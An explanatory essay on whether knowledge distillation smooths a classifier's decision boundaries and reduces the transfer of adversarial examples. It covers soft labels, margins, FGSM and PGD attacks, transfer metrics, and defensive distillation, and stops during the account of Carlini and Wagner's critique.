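# Whether Knowledge Distillation Smooths Decision Boundaries and Reduces the Transfer of Adversarial Examples

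## What do distillation, decision boundaries and adversarial transfer mean?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers use it mainly to get a small model that takes little compute to run and performs nearly as well as a large one. In 2006, Buciluă and colleagues used a similar method to compress a large group of models into a single small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its present form and name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

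Researchers soon credited distillation with a side benefit, resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. One version of this idea is that distillation smooths the student's decision boundaries, so that fewer adversarial examples built against another network fool it. Most of the terms needed to evaluate this idea come from image classification, as do most of the experiments.

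### Logits, temperature and the distillation loss

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a network with three classes (cat, dog, truck) gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 0. At $T=1$, the softmax probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T=4$, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The higher temperature makes the distribution more even but keeps the classes in the same order.

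An ordinary label for this photograph assigns 1 to cat and 0 to everything else. A soft label is a full distribution like the ones above, and the relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry extra information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may give an image of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. On easy tasks, these probabilities can be as small as one in a million or one in a billion, too close to zero to have much effect on training. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to affect it.

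Training adjusts a network's weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. The standard distillation loss adds two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, q^{(1)}\big) + T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big)$$

The first part is the cross-entropy on the true label $y$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct class at temperature 1. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, between the teacher's softened probabilities $p$ and the student's softened probabilities $q$, both computed at the same high temperature. It is zero when the two distributions match. Many papers use cross-entropy here instead, but the two differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so the student's training is the same. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

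In practice each part also gets a weight. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. Later papers are less consistent about the weights. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) lists temperatures of 3 to 5 and a weight of 0.9 as popular choices, but its formula puts the 0.9 on the true labels. The paper cites Hinton's for the number, so its formula may simply have the two weights swapped.

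The factor $T^2$ keeps the two parts in balance. The slope of the soft part with respect to the student's logit $z_i$, before the correction, is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. That is one division by $T$. The difference $q_i - p_i$ shrinks as well, because a high temperature pushes both distributions towards uniform. If $T$ is large compared with the logits, and the logits of each network average zero, the slope comes to about

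$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ the number of classes. Take the teacher with logits 4, 2 and 0 again, and a student that so far gives all three classes the same logit. The slope on the cat logit is −0.53 at $T=1$ but only −0.043 at $T=4$. Multiplying by 16 brings it back to −0.69, close to the −0.67 that comes from the true label. The approximation also shows that distillation at a high temperature amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly. More than a decade on, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes the factor as the convention, and *REDistill* (2026) derives it afresh for a different loss, with temperatures of about 4 as the standard.

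Other forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's internal features, or the relations between examples, instead of the final probabilities. Whatever the form, most comparisons use an independent student as the control. It has the same architecture as the distilled student but learns from the ordinary labels without a teacher.

### Boundaries, margins and attacks

An image with a thousand pixels is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest logits are equal. If someone altered the photograph above until its cat and dog logits were equal, it would lie on the boundary.

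The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the distance for a pair of classes as the size of the smallest change to the input that produces a tie. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network of realistic size, so they replace each logit $f_i$ with a straight-line approximation around the input, which gives

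$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x)\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the two scores, and the bottom is the rate at which that gap can close as the input changes. Elsayed and colleagues warn against confusing the margin in input space with the gap in scores. Suppose the cat–dog gap is 2 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.5, for a margin of 4. A temperature of 4 divides every logit by 4, which shrinks the gap to 0.5 and the rate to 0.125, so the margin is still 4. Raising the temperature of a finished network therefore makes its probabilities less extreme without moving its boundary, and distillation can only move the boundary through training.

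The L2 size of a change to an image is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity but 2.8 in L2. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Every pixel then moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in its own harmful direction:

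$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so this is an attack with an L-infinity limit. (For an L2 limit, the attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient itself.) Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the attack is strong because many small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and the weights average 0.05 in size, moving each pixel by 0.1 can shift the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9, which is more than enough to erase a lead of 2. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

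FGSM takes a single step, so it relies on the gradient at the starting point staying accurate along the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) doesn't make that assumption. It takes a small FGSM-like step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again, pulling the image back inside the permitted limit whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD a standard test. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, 2020), for example, ran PGD with 20 steps of 0.003 and a limit of 0.031 per pixel. Both FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks here, meaning the attacker has full access to the target network's weights and gradients.

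### Counting transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a network other than the one used to compute it. The network that supplies the gradients is the source, and the other is the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) call them the surrogate and the victim in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and point out that transfer is a security problem because an attacker with a good surrogate needs no access to the victim.

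An adversarial change transfers when it moves the image across both networks' decision boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far away these boundaries were for small networks on MNIST. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and an undefended target network's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. Their attack moved images by 5, which was more than enough to cross both boundaries.

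The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source that also fool the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the most popular measure as the fraction of these examples that the target misclassifies. This fraction includes errors the target would have made without the attack. Suppose 1,000 altered images fool the source but have no effect on two targets. If one target already misclassified 50 of the original images and the other 150, the measured transfer rates are 5% and 15%, even though no attack transferred. The measure can therefore make a less accurate network look more vulnerable, and a distilled student often differs in accuracy from its independent control.

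Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack and that fool the source after it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, writes the same rule as a conditional probability, for a source $F$, a target $G$ and an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$P\big[\,G(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq y\,\big]$$

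The last condition keeps a weak attack on the source from passing for a failure to transfer.

Some papers count a different set of images. Sarfraz and colleagues attack only the test images that the source and target models both classify correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) requires the target to classify the original image correctly, but does not require the altered image to fool the source. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), Ojha, Li and colleagues keep only the altered images that fool the teacher, and their description of the experiment includes no condition on the students' answers to the original images. Comparing percentages across these papers is risky without checking which images each one includes in the denominator.

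### Three things called smooth

The word "smooth" does a lot of work in this literature, and it covers properties that need not go together.

"Smooth" can mean that there is a limit on how fast a model's outputs change. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs, so a small $L$ means a small change to the image can make only a small change to the output. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses "smooth" in this sense, which concerns the size of the output gradients.

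"Smooth" can also mean that something bends little. The loss gradient may change slowly as the input changes (input smoothness), in which case a single FGSM step already points roughly the right way. Or the boundary itself may curve only gently. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures the boundary's curvature in each direction at points near test images. Zero means flat, and a positive value means that the boundary bows in towards the image. Neither small gradients nor a flat boundary implies the other. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 makes the scores a hundred times as steep but does not change the boundary. A flat boundary can also pass very close to an image, although in the paper's comparison, adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples as well as clean data, had boundaries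 that were both flatter and farther from the images than those of ordinary networks.

A trained network is at a flat minimum if its loss hardly changes when its weights change slightly. This kind of smoothness concerns weights rather than inputs, and it is only loosely linked to the other kinds. Suppose a network uses rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output for every input unchanged, so the decision boundary and all the input gradients stay the same. But the loss's sensitivity to a weight change of a given size in either layer changes a great deal.

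### Four directions of transfer

"Less transfer" is ambiguous too, because the amount of transfer between two networks can depend on which one is the source. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 19.6% of the examples built on an ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those built on the adversarially trained one.

In distillation, adversarial examples can transfer between the teacher, the student and any outside model. Transfer from teacher to student tests whether the student has inherited the teacher's particular weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues attacked teachers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, then tried the images that fooled them on distilled and independently trained students. Transfer from student to teacher matters when an attacker has a small public model and wants to fool the larger private model it was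 distilled from. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tracks student-to-teacher transfer as a sign of whether a student will pick up its teacher's robustness.

Transfer from an outside model to the distilled model is the direction most relevant to the smoothing claim, because smoothing is supposed to protect the student from attacks built on other models. Ojha and colleagues test this with images computed on a separate network that took no part in the distillation. Finally, an attacker may distil a student specifically to use it as a source of attacks on an outside model, and *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) explores that use. A student could do well in one of these directions and badly in another.

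### The claim as a chain

Put together, the argument for distillation runs in four steps:

1. Soft labels regularise the student, which means that they discourage it from fitting accidents of its training data.
2. A regularised student computes a smoother function of its input.
3. A smoother function has flatter decision boundaries.
4. Adversarial examples from other models transfer less often to a network with flatter boundaries.

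*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes distillation and label smoothing with one formula. The training target is $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha q'$, where $q$ is the ordinary label. In distillation, $q'$ is the teacher's prediction. In label smoothing, $q'$ is the uniform distribution, so with three classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets a target of about 0.93 and each of the others about 0.03. Both methods constrain the model's outputs for the wrong classes as well as the right one.

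Sarfraz and colleagues come closest to the claim that distillation reduces adversarial transfer. They found that adversarial examples transferred less from the teacher to students trained on its softened outputs than to students from several other distillation methods, and suggested that distillation might have made those students more robust. They cite defensive distillation, a 2015 proposal to protect a network against attack by distilling it into another with the same architecture. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still repeats the broader claim that distillation improves robustness, a few lines after noting that Carlini and Wagner had designed attacks that distillation did not stop.

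Steps 3 and 4 require more than their wording suggests. In step 2, "smooth" describes how steeply the outputs change, but in step 3 it describes the shape of the boundary. Step 4 involves two networks rather than one, because whether an example transfers depends on where both the source's and the target's boundaries lie.

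## Do soft labels make students generalise better?

Distilled students usually do better on new data than independent students. On standard image datasets the improvement is often around one percentage point, and it can be much larger when the ordinary labels are noisy or the student has little data. Researchers disagree about the cause, and only some of their explanations give any reason to expect a smoother function.

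### Information about the wrong classes

In an ordinary dataset, every handwritten 2 has the same label, but a teacher's outputs vary from one 2 to the next because some look a bit like a 3 and others like a 7. Hinton and colleagues argued that a student can learn from these differences how the teacher generalises. On MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained on the large one's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

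They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student never saw a 3, but it did see soft labels that gave other digits some probability of being one, and it classified 87% of the test 3s correctly. Most of its errors came from the constant that the network adds to the logit for 3, which was far too low. After the researchers raised this constant, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. (They chose the new value on the test set, so the second figure is somewhat generous.)

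"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a speech experiment in which soft labels recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on less data. A network with 85 million parameters classified short slices of audio into 14,000 classes of speech sound. Trained with ordinary labels, it got 58.9% of test slices right when it had the full set of about 700 million examples, but only 44.5% when it had 3% of them. With soft labels on the same 3%, it got 57.0%. But the soft labels came from a network trained on all the data, so they carried information from the other 97% of the examples. A student whose teacher has seen only the student's own data may gain less.

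### Less noise in the training objective

Soft labels might also help by making the training loss less random. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start from the fact that some inputs are ambiguous. Suppose that 60% of the animals that look like the one in a blurred photograph are cats and 40% are dogs. An ordinary label has to be one or the other. If the student currently gives cat a probability of 0.7, its loss is 0.36 when the label is cat and 1.20 when it is dog. If the target is instead the true distribution (0.6, 0.4), the loss is always 0.70, which is the average of the other two weighted by how often each label occurs.

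Let $\hat R(f;S)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on a sample $S$ of $N$ examples with ordinary labels, and $\hat R_*(f;S)$ the average loss on the same inputs with the true class probabilities as targets. Both equal the model's true expected loss on average, but

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R_*(f;S)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat R(f;S)\big]$$

The difference between the two sides is the part of the variance that comes from the labels alone:

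$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y|x}\,\ell(y, f(x))\big]$$

where $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the loss on input $x$ if its label is $y$. For 100 photographs like the blurred one, the average loss with ordinary labels has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and with the true probabilities it has none. The two sides are equal if every input has only one possible class, or if the model has the same loss on all the possible classes.

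Menon and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known true probabilities. When the sample was small, a linear student trained on those probabilities was clearly more accurate than one trained on ordinary labels, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew. They also derived a tighter bound on the student's expected loss. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that the inequality follows directly from a standard identity about variance, and argues that it doesn't explain why the student should be more accurate.

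Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities. If $p^t(x)$ is the teacher's distribution, $p^*(x)$ the true one, $\tilde R$ the average loss with the teacher's soft labels and $R$ the true expected loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big] + O\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x)-p^*(x)\|_2\Big)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the sample grows, but the second, which comes from the teacher's errors, doesn't. If the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.9 for the blurred photograph, the student will learn 0.9 however many similar photographs it sees, and will be overconfident, though cat is still the best answer. If the teacher gives cat 0.4, the student will learn the wrong answer.

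On this account, a good teacher needs good probabilities but need not be the most accurate. Menon and colleagues trained teachers of 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and distilled each into an 8-layer student. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also found that students trained with less noise and reached higher accuracy when their teachers' probabilities were closer to the true ones.

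For language models, a teacher with better probabilities does not always produce a better student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters with many teachers. A teacher of the same size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% relative to ordinary training. A teacher of 8 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, raised it by only 2.8%, although its probabilities for held-out text were much better. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit and, according to Menon and colleagues, may be loose.

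The analysis also assumes that teacher and student learn from separate data, whereas in most experiments they share a training set. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied the shared case for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a student that sees only some of the teacher's input features. They proved that a student trained on the teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on ordinary labels, but with less random error during training. This advantage grows with the variance of the labels. In this setting, soft labels reduce noise and speed up training, but they don't move the final decision boundary or make the learned function smoother. The theorem doesn't carry over to deep networks, which have many possible solutions and are rarely trained to convergence.

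### How large the gains are

Sarfraz and colleagues compared nine distillation methods on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes, and trained every model from five random starting points. The table gives their average test accuracies for standard distillation at a temperature of 4. The students are residual networks (ResNet) and wide residual networks (WRN), and the first number in each name is the number of layers.

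| Student | CIFAR-10, independent | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-100, independent | CIFAR-100, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 87.64% | 88.80% | 71.78% | 72.78% |
| ResNet-14 | 91.44% | 92.50% | 76.95% | 78.18% |
| ResNet-20 | 92.64% | 93.25% | 77.92% | 79.58% |
| ResNet-26 | 93.32% | 93.58% | 78.82% | 79.73% |
| WRN-10-2 | 90.62% | 91.72% | 67.99% | 67.70% |
| WRN-16-2 | 93.95% | 94.28% | 72.35% | 74.12% |
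| WRN-28-2 | 94.82% | 94.97% | 74.93% | 76.08% |
| WRN-40-2 | 95.01% | 95.12% | 75.94% | 77.07% |

On CIFAR-10, the smallest students gain a little over one point and the largest gain almost nothing. WRN-40-2 gains 0.11 points from a teacher of its own architecture, which is about the standard deviation between runs. On CIFAR-100, seven of the eight students gain between 0.9 and 1.8 points. The eighth, WRN-10-2, loses 0.29 points, which is well within its spread of about 0.55.

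Some of the other methods lowered accuracy. Attention transfer, which trains the student to focus on the same parts of the image as the teacher, reduced ResNet-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.64% to 86.07%. ONE, in which several branches of one network teach each other, reduced WRN-10-2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 57.38%.

The gains were far larger when Sarfraz and colleagues corrupted the training labels. They gave each CIFAR-10 label a 20% chance of being replaced by a randomly drawn class. A WRN-16-2 trained without distillation then reached 79.44% on the test set, and a distilled one reached 87.23%. The teacher, trained with the same rate of label noise, reached 82.66%, more than four points below the distilled student. With 40% noise, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 64.47% to 76.32%.

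This is roughly what the variance argument predicts. A random draw from ten classes sometimes returns the right one, so at 20% noise a photograph of a cat has the label cat with a probability of 0.82 and each of the nine other labels with a probability of 0.02. A teacher that has learned from thousands of cats can get closer to this distribution than a single label, which may be wrong. Attention transfer, which doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, reached only 79.59% at the same noise rate, hardly better than training without a teacher.

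### Is distillation only label smoothing?

In 2020, Yuan and colleagues argued that distillation is a form of label smoothing, which needs no teacher. They noted that the two have similar loss functions, and that students improved about as much with a poorly trained teacher, or with artificial soft labels and no teacher, as with a good teacher. If they are right, distillation works by discouraging overconfidence, and the similarities between classes contribute little.

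Müller, Kornblith and Hinton had already found evidence against this in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). They trained one MNIST teacher on ordinary labels and another with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher was slightly better, with a test error of 0.59% against 0.67%, but its student was worse, at 0.91% against 0.74%. This appears to be because label smoothing pushes all the examples of a class towards the same internal representation, at equal distances from the other classes. The teacher then gives nearly every 2 the same soft label, so the student can no longer learn from the labels which 2s look like 3s. On CIFAR-10, every student of a teacher trained on ordinary labels beat the students trained with label smoothing alone.

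Distillation and label smoothing can also have opposite effects on confidence. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) compared them on four text classification tasks, with the language model BERT as the teacher and its smaller version DistilBERT as the student. It measured the entropy of the student's predictions, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. On a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, a student trained with neither method had an average entropy of 0.11. Label smoothing raised it to 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes, while distillation lowered it to 0.05. Distillation also lowered entropy on the other three tasks.

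When Sultan reversed the roles and the less confident DistilBERT taught BERT, the student's entropy rose on three of the four tasks, though much less than under label smoothing. The student seems to take on its teacher's level of confidence. The accuracy figures come from one run per setting, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the differences in entropy are large. However, *On Student-Teacher Deviations in Distillation* (2023) describes students that exaggerate their teacher's high or low confidence, so the match isn't exact.

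These results are awkward for the smoothing claim. If soft labels worked by making the student more cautious, one might expect its probabilities to change more gently between classes. Sultan's distilled students were mostly more confident than independent ones, so there is no general reason to expect this. (Sultan did not measure how the outputs changed with the input.)

Recent studies comparing the accuracy of the two methods reach mixed conclusions. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on a full dataset and students on various fractions of it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation via Cross-Entropy*, tried both methods on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation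 in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher's output with a uniform distribution, which amounts to label smoothing, and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table gives accuracies, using the best of three soft-label weights for Mason-Williams and colleagues.

| Experiment | Ordinary labels | Uniform smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% of the data (Lanzillotta and colleagues) | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
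| CIFAR-100, all the data (Lanzillotta and colleagues) | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet (Yang and colleagues) | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| TinyImageNet, smaller student (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 50.3% | 51.2% | 50.4% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| SpeechCommands, spoken words (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
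| TinyShakespeare, text prediction (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

Lanzillotta and colleagues reject the label-smoothing account, mainly because distillation helps a student with little data much more than label smoothing does. Their result is strong evidence that soft labels can carry information. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025) gives evidence that soft labels can even pass on what a teacher has memorised about examples the student never sees. But in the 10% experiment the teacher had ten times as much data as the student, and in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment the teacher also had more data. The full-data row is the fairer test of ordinary distillation, and there distillation beats label smoothing by 1.6 points.

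Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often acts as a regulariser, since uniform targets matched or beat the teacher's soft labels in several of their experiments. Part of the explanation may be that some teachers' soft labels were almost the same as ordinary ones. The TinyImageNet teacher, for example, had an average training loss of about 0.0014, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 99.9% on the correct class, and the main experiments used a temperature of 1, which leaves such probabilities unchanged. This can't fully explain the result, because on SpeechCommands the students did become measurably more like their teacher, and uniform targets still did slightly better.

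Distillation is more than label smoothing, at least when the teacher's probabilities contain information missing from the student's own labels. But an improvement of a point or less on a small dataset is weak evidence that the student has learned anything about class similarity, since uniform targets can produce the same improvement.

### What accuracy implies about attacks

Better test accuracy does help directly by raising the upper limit on accuracy under attack, because images that a model misclassifies without an attack also count as errors under attack. ResNet-8's gain of 1.16 points on CIFAR-10 raises that limit by the same amount.

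Accuracy on natural images sets a ceiling on accuracy under attack, but it doesn't determine how far below that ceiling a model will fall. For example, two linear classifiers might label images of 785 pixels by the sign of a score. The first pixel is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 784 pixels are 0 in every natural image. Both classifiers give the first pixel a weight of 1, but classifier A gives each of the others a weight of 0 and classifier B gives each of them 0.05. Both label every natural image correctly. If an attacker starts from an image with a score of 1 and moves every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, A's score falls to 0.9 and its answer stays the same, while B's score falls to about −3 and it gets the image wrong.

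Soft labels would not fix B, because a pixel that is always 0 in training provides no information about its own weight, whatever the labels are. Real images are not this simple, but they also vary much more in some directions than in others, and an attacker can use directions that the test set hardly covers.

The theoretical arguments for soft labels do not fill this gap either. Menon and colleagues' inequality compares two estimates of the loss of one fixed model, so it does not limit how sharply that model's output can change with its input. Papernot and colleagues argued in 2015 that training on soft labels makes a network less sensitive to its input, but that is a separate claim about gradients and needs its own evidence.

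Accuracy and resistance to transferred attacks were only loosely connected in Sarfraz and colleagues' student models. On CIFAR-10, attention transfer and standard distillation came within one point of each other in accuracy for seven of the eight student architectures, but attacks built on the teacher fooled the attention-transfer students considerably more often.

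## Does defensive distillation smooth a classifier or only hide its gradients?

The idea that distillation smooths a classifier comes largely from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which proposed defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers depend on large gradients, because a large gradient lets a small change to the input produce a large change in the output. If training made the gradients around each input smaller, an attacker would have to change the input more. They described reducing the gradients in this way as smoothing the model.

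The method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, with its softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and keep its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a student of the same architecture on the soft labels alone, at the same temperature.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it.

In ordinary distillation, the teacher trains at a temperature of 1 and only the soft labels use a higher one. An important difference is that defensive distillation also trains the teacher at the high temperature.

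It isn't obvious why the student should be harder to attack than the teacher. The student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so a perfect student would behave the same as the teacher. Papernot and colleagues pointed this out and answered that real training uses a limited number of examples and doesn't find the best solution, so the student differs from the teacher, and in their experiments it was harder to attack.

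### Two arguments for a smoother student

The main argument concerns the Jacobian, which is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For the probability $F_i$ of class $i$ and the pixel $x_j$, it is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

where the $z$ are the logits. The temperature appears as a divisor at the front and again inside each probability, since the softmax divides the logits by it. Papernot and colleagues concluded that raising $T$ shrinks every slope, provided the logits stay fixed.

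With two classes, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)/T$ times the rate at which the logit gap changes, where $p$ is the probability of the leading class. Suppose the gap is 3 and changes by 1 per unit of input. The slope of the probability is 0.045 at $T=1$, rises to 0.075 at $T=2$ because the higher temperature pulls $p$ away from 1, and falls to 0.0025 at $T=100$. Once the temperature is large compared with the logits, the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

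However, the student runs at a temperature of 1, where dividing by $T$ has no effect. Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to remain because resetting the temperature does not change the weights. They called this an intuition and said it needed more formal analysis. The derivation also assumes that the logits stay fixed as $T$ rises, but nothing in the training keeps them fixed.

Papernot and colleagues also argued from learning theory that the student generalises well. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss on any input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved that a stable procedure generalises if it also brings the training loss close to its minimum as the data grow. Papernot and colleagues observed that, at a suitable temperature, two teachers whose training sets differ by one example produce nearly the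 same soft labels, and they took this to mean that defensive distillation is stable. They added that they had not strictly proved that the student generalises better than a network trained without distillation.

Similar soft labels are weak evidence of stability, because every network's outputs are close to uniform at a high temperature. In the CIFAR-10 network that Papernot and colleagues trained, the largest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.14 at $T=20$ and 0.11 at $T=40$, compared with 0.1 for a uniform output. Any two teachers will produce similar labels at such temperatures, and resetting the temperature to 1 magnifies whatever differences remain. The theorem also concerns the average loss on new examples from the same source, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input near a given one.

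### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. The attack uses the Jacobian to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the network towards a chosen wrong class. It sets the highest-ranked pixels to an extreme value and repeats, stopping after 112 changes if it has not succeeded. The team took 100 images from each dataset and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, making 900 attempts per network.

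| Distillation temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At a temperature of 100, the attack almost never worked on MNIST and worked about one time in twenty on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images never fell by more than 1.4 points. At a temperature of 1, the student still learns from soft labels, but the temperature does not soften them further. The attack then succeeded nearly as often as it had without distillation on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10, so soft labels alone gave little or no protection in this experiment.

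The gradients shrank as predicted. Without distillation, the average gradient was larger than 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At $T=100$, this was true of only 172 images, and the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 images.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much of an image an attacker had to alter. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T=20$. But they measured this with the same attack, so the figure would also rise if the attack were failing for reasons unrelated to the boundary. They did not expect such a failure, arguing that existing attacks were close to optimal whatever the target and that an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

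### Where the gradients went

The following year, Carlini and Wagner found a way to defeat defensive distillation. They described it briefly in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) and more fully in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their explanation starts with the size of the logits.

During training at temperature $T$, the loss depends only on the logits divided by $T$. To give one of two classes a probability of 0.95, a network needs a logit gap of about 3 at $T=1$ and about 300 at $T=100$. A network trained at $T=100$ therefore learns logits about a hundred times larger, which cancels the effect of the temperature. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T=100$. When the temperature goes back to 1,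 the softmax receives these larger logits undivided.
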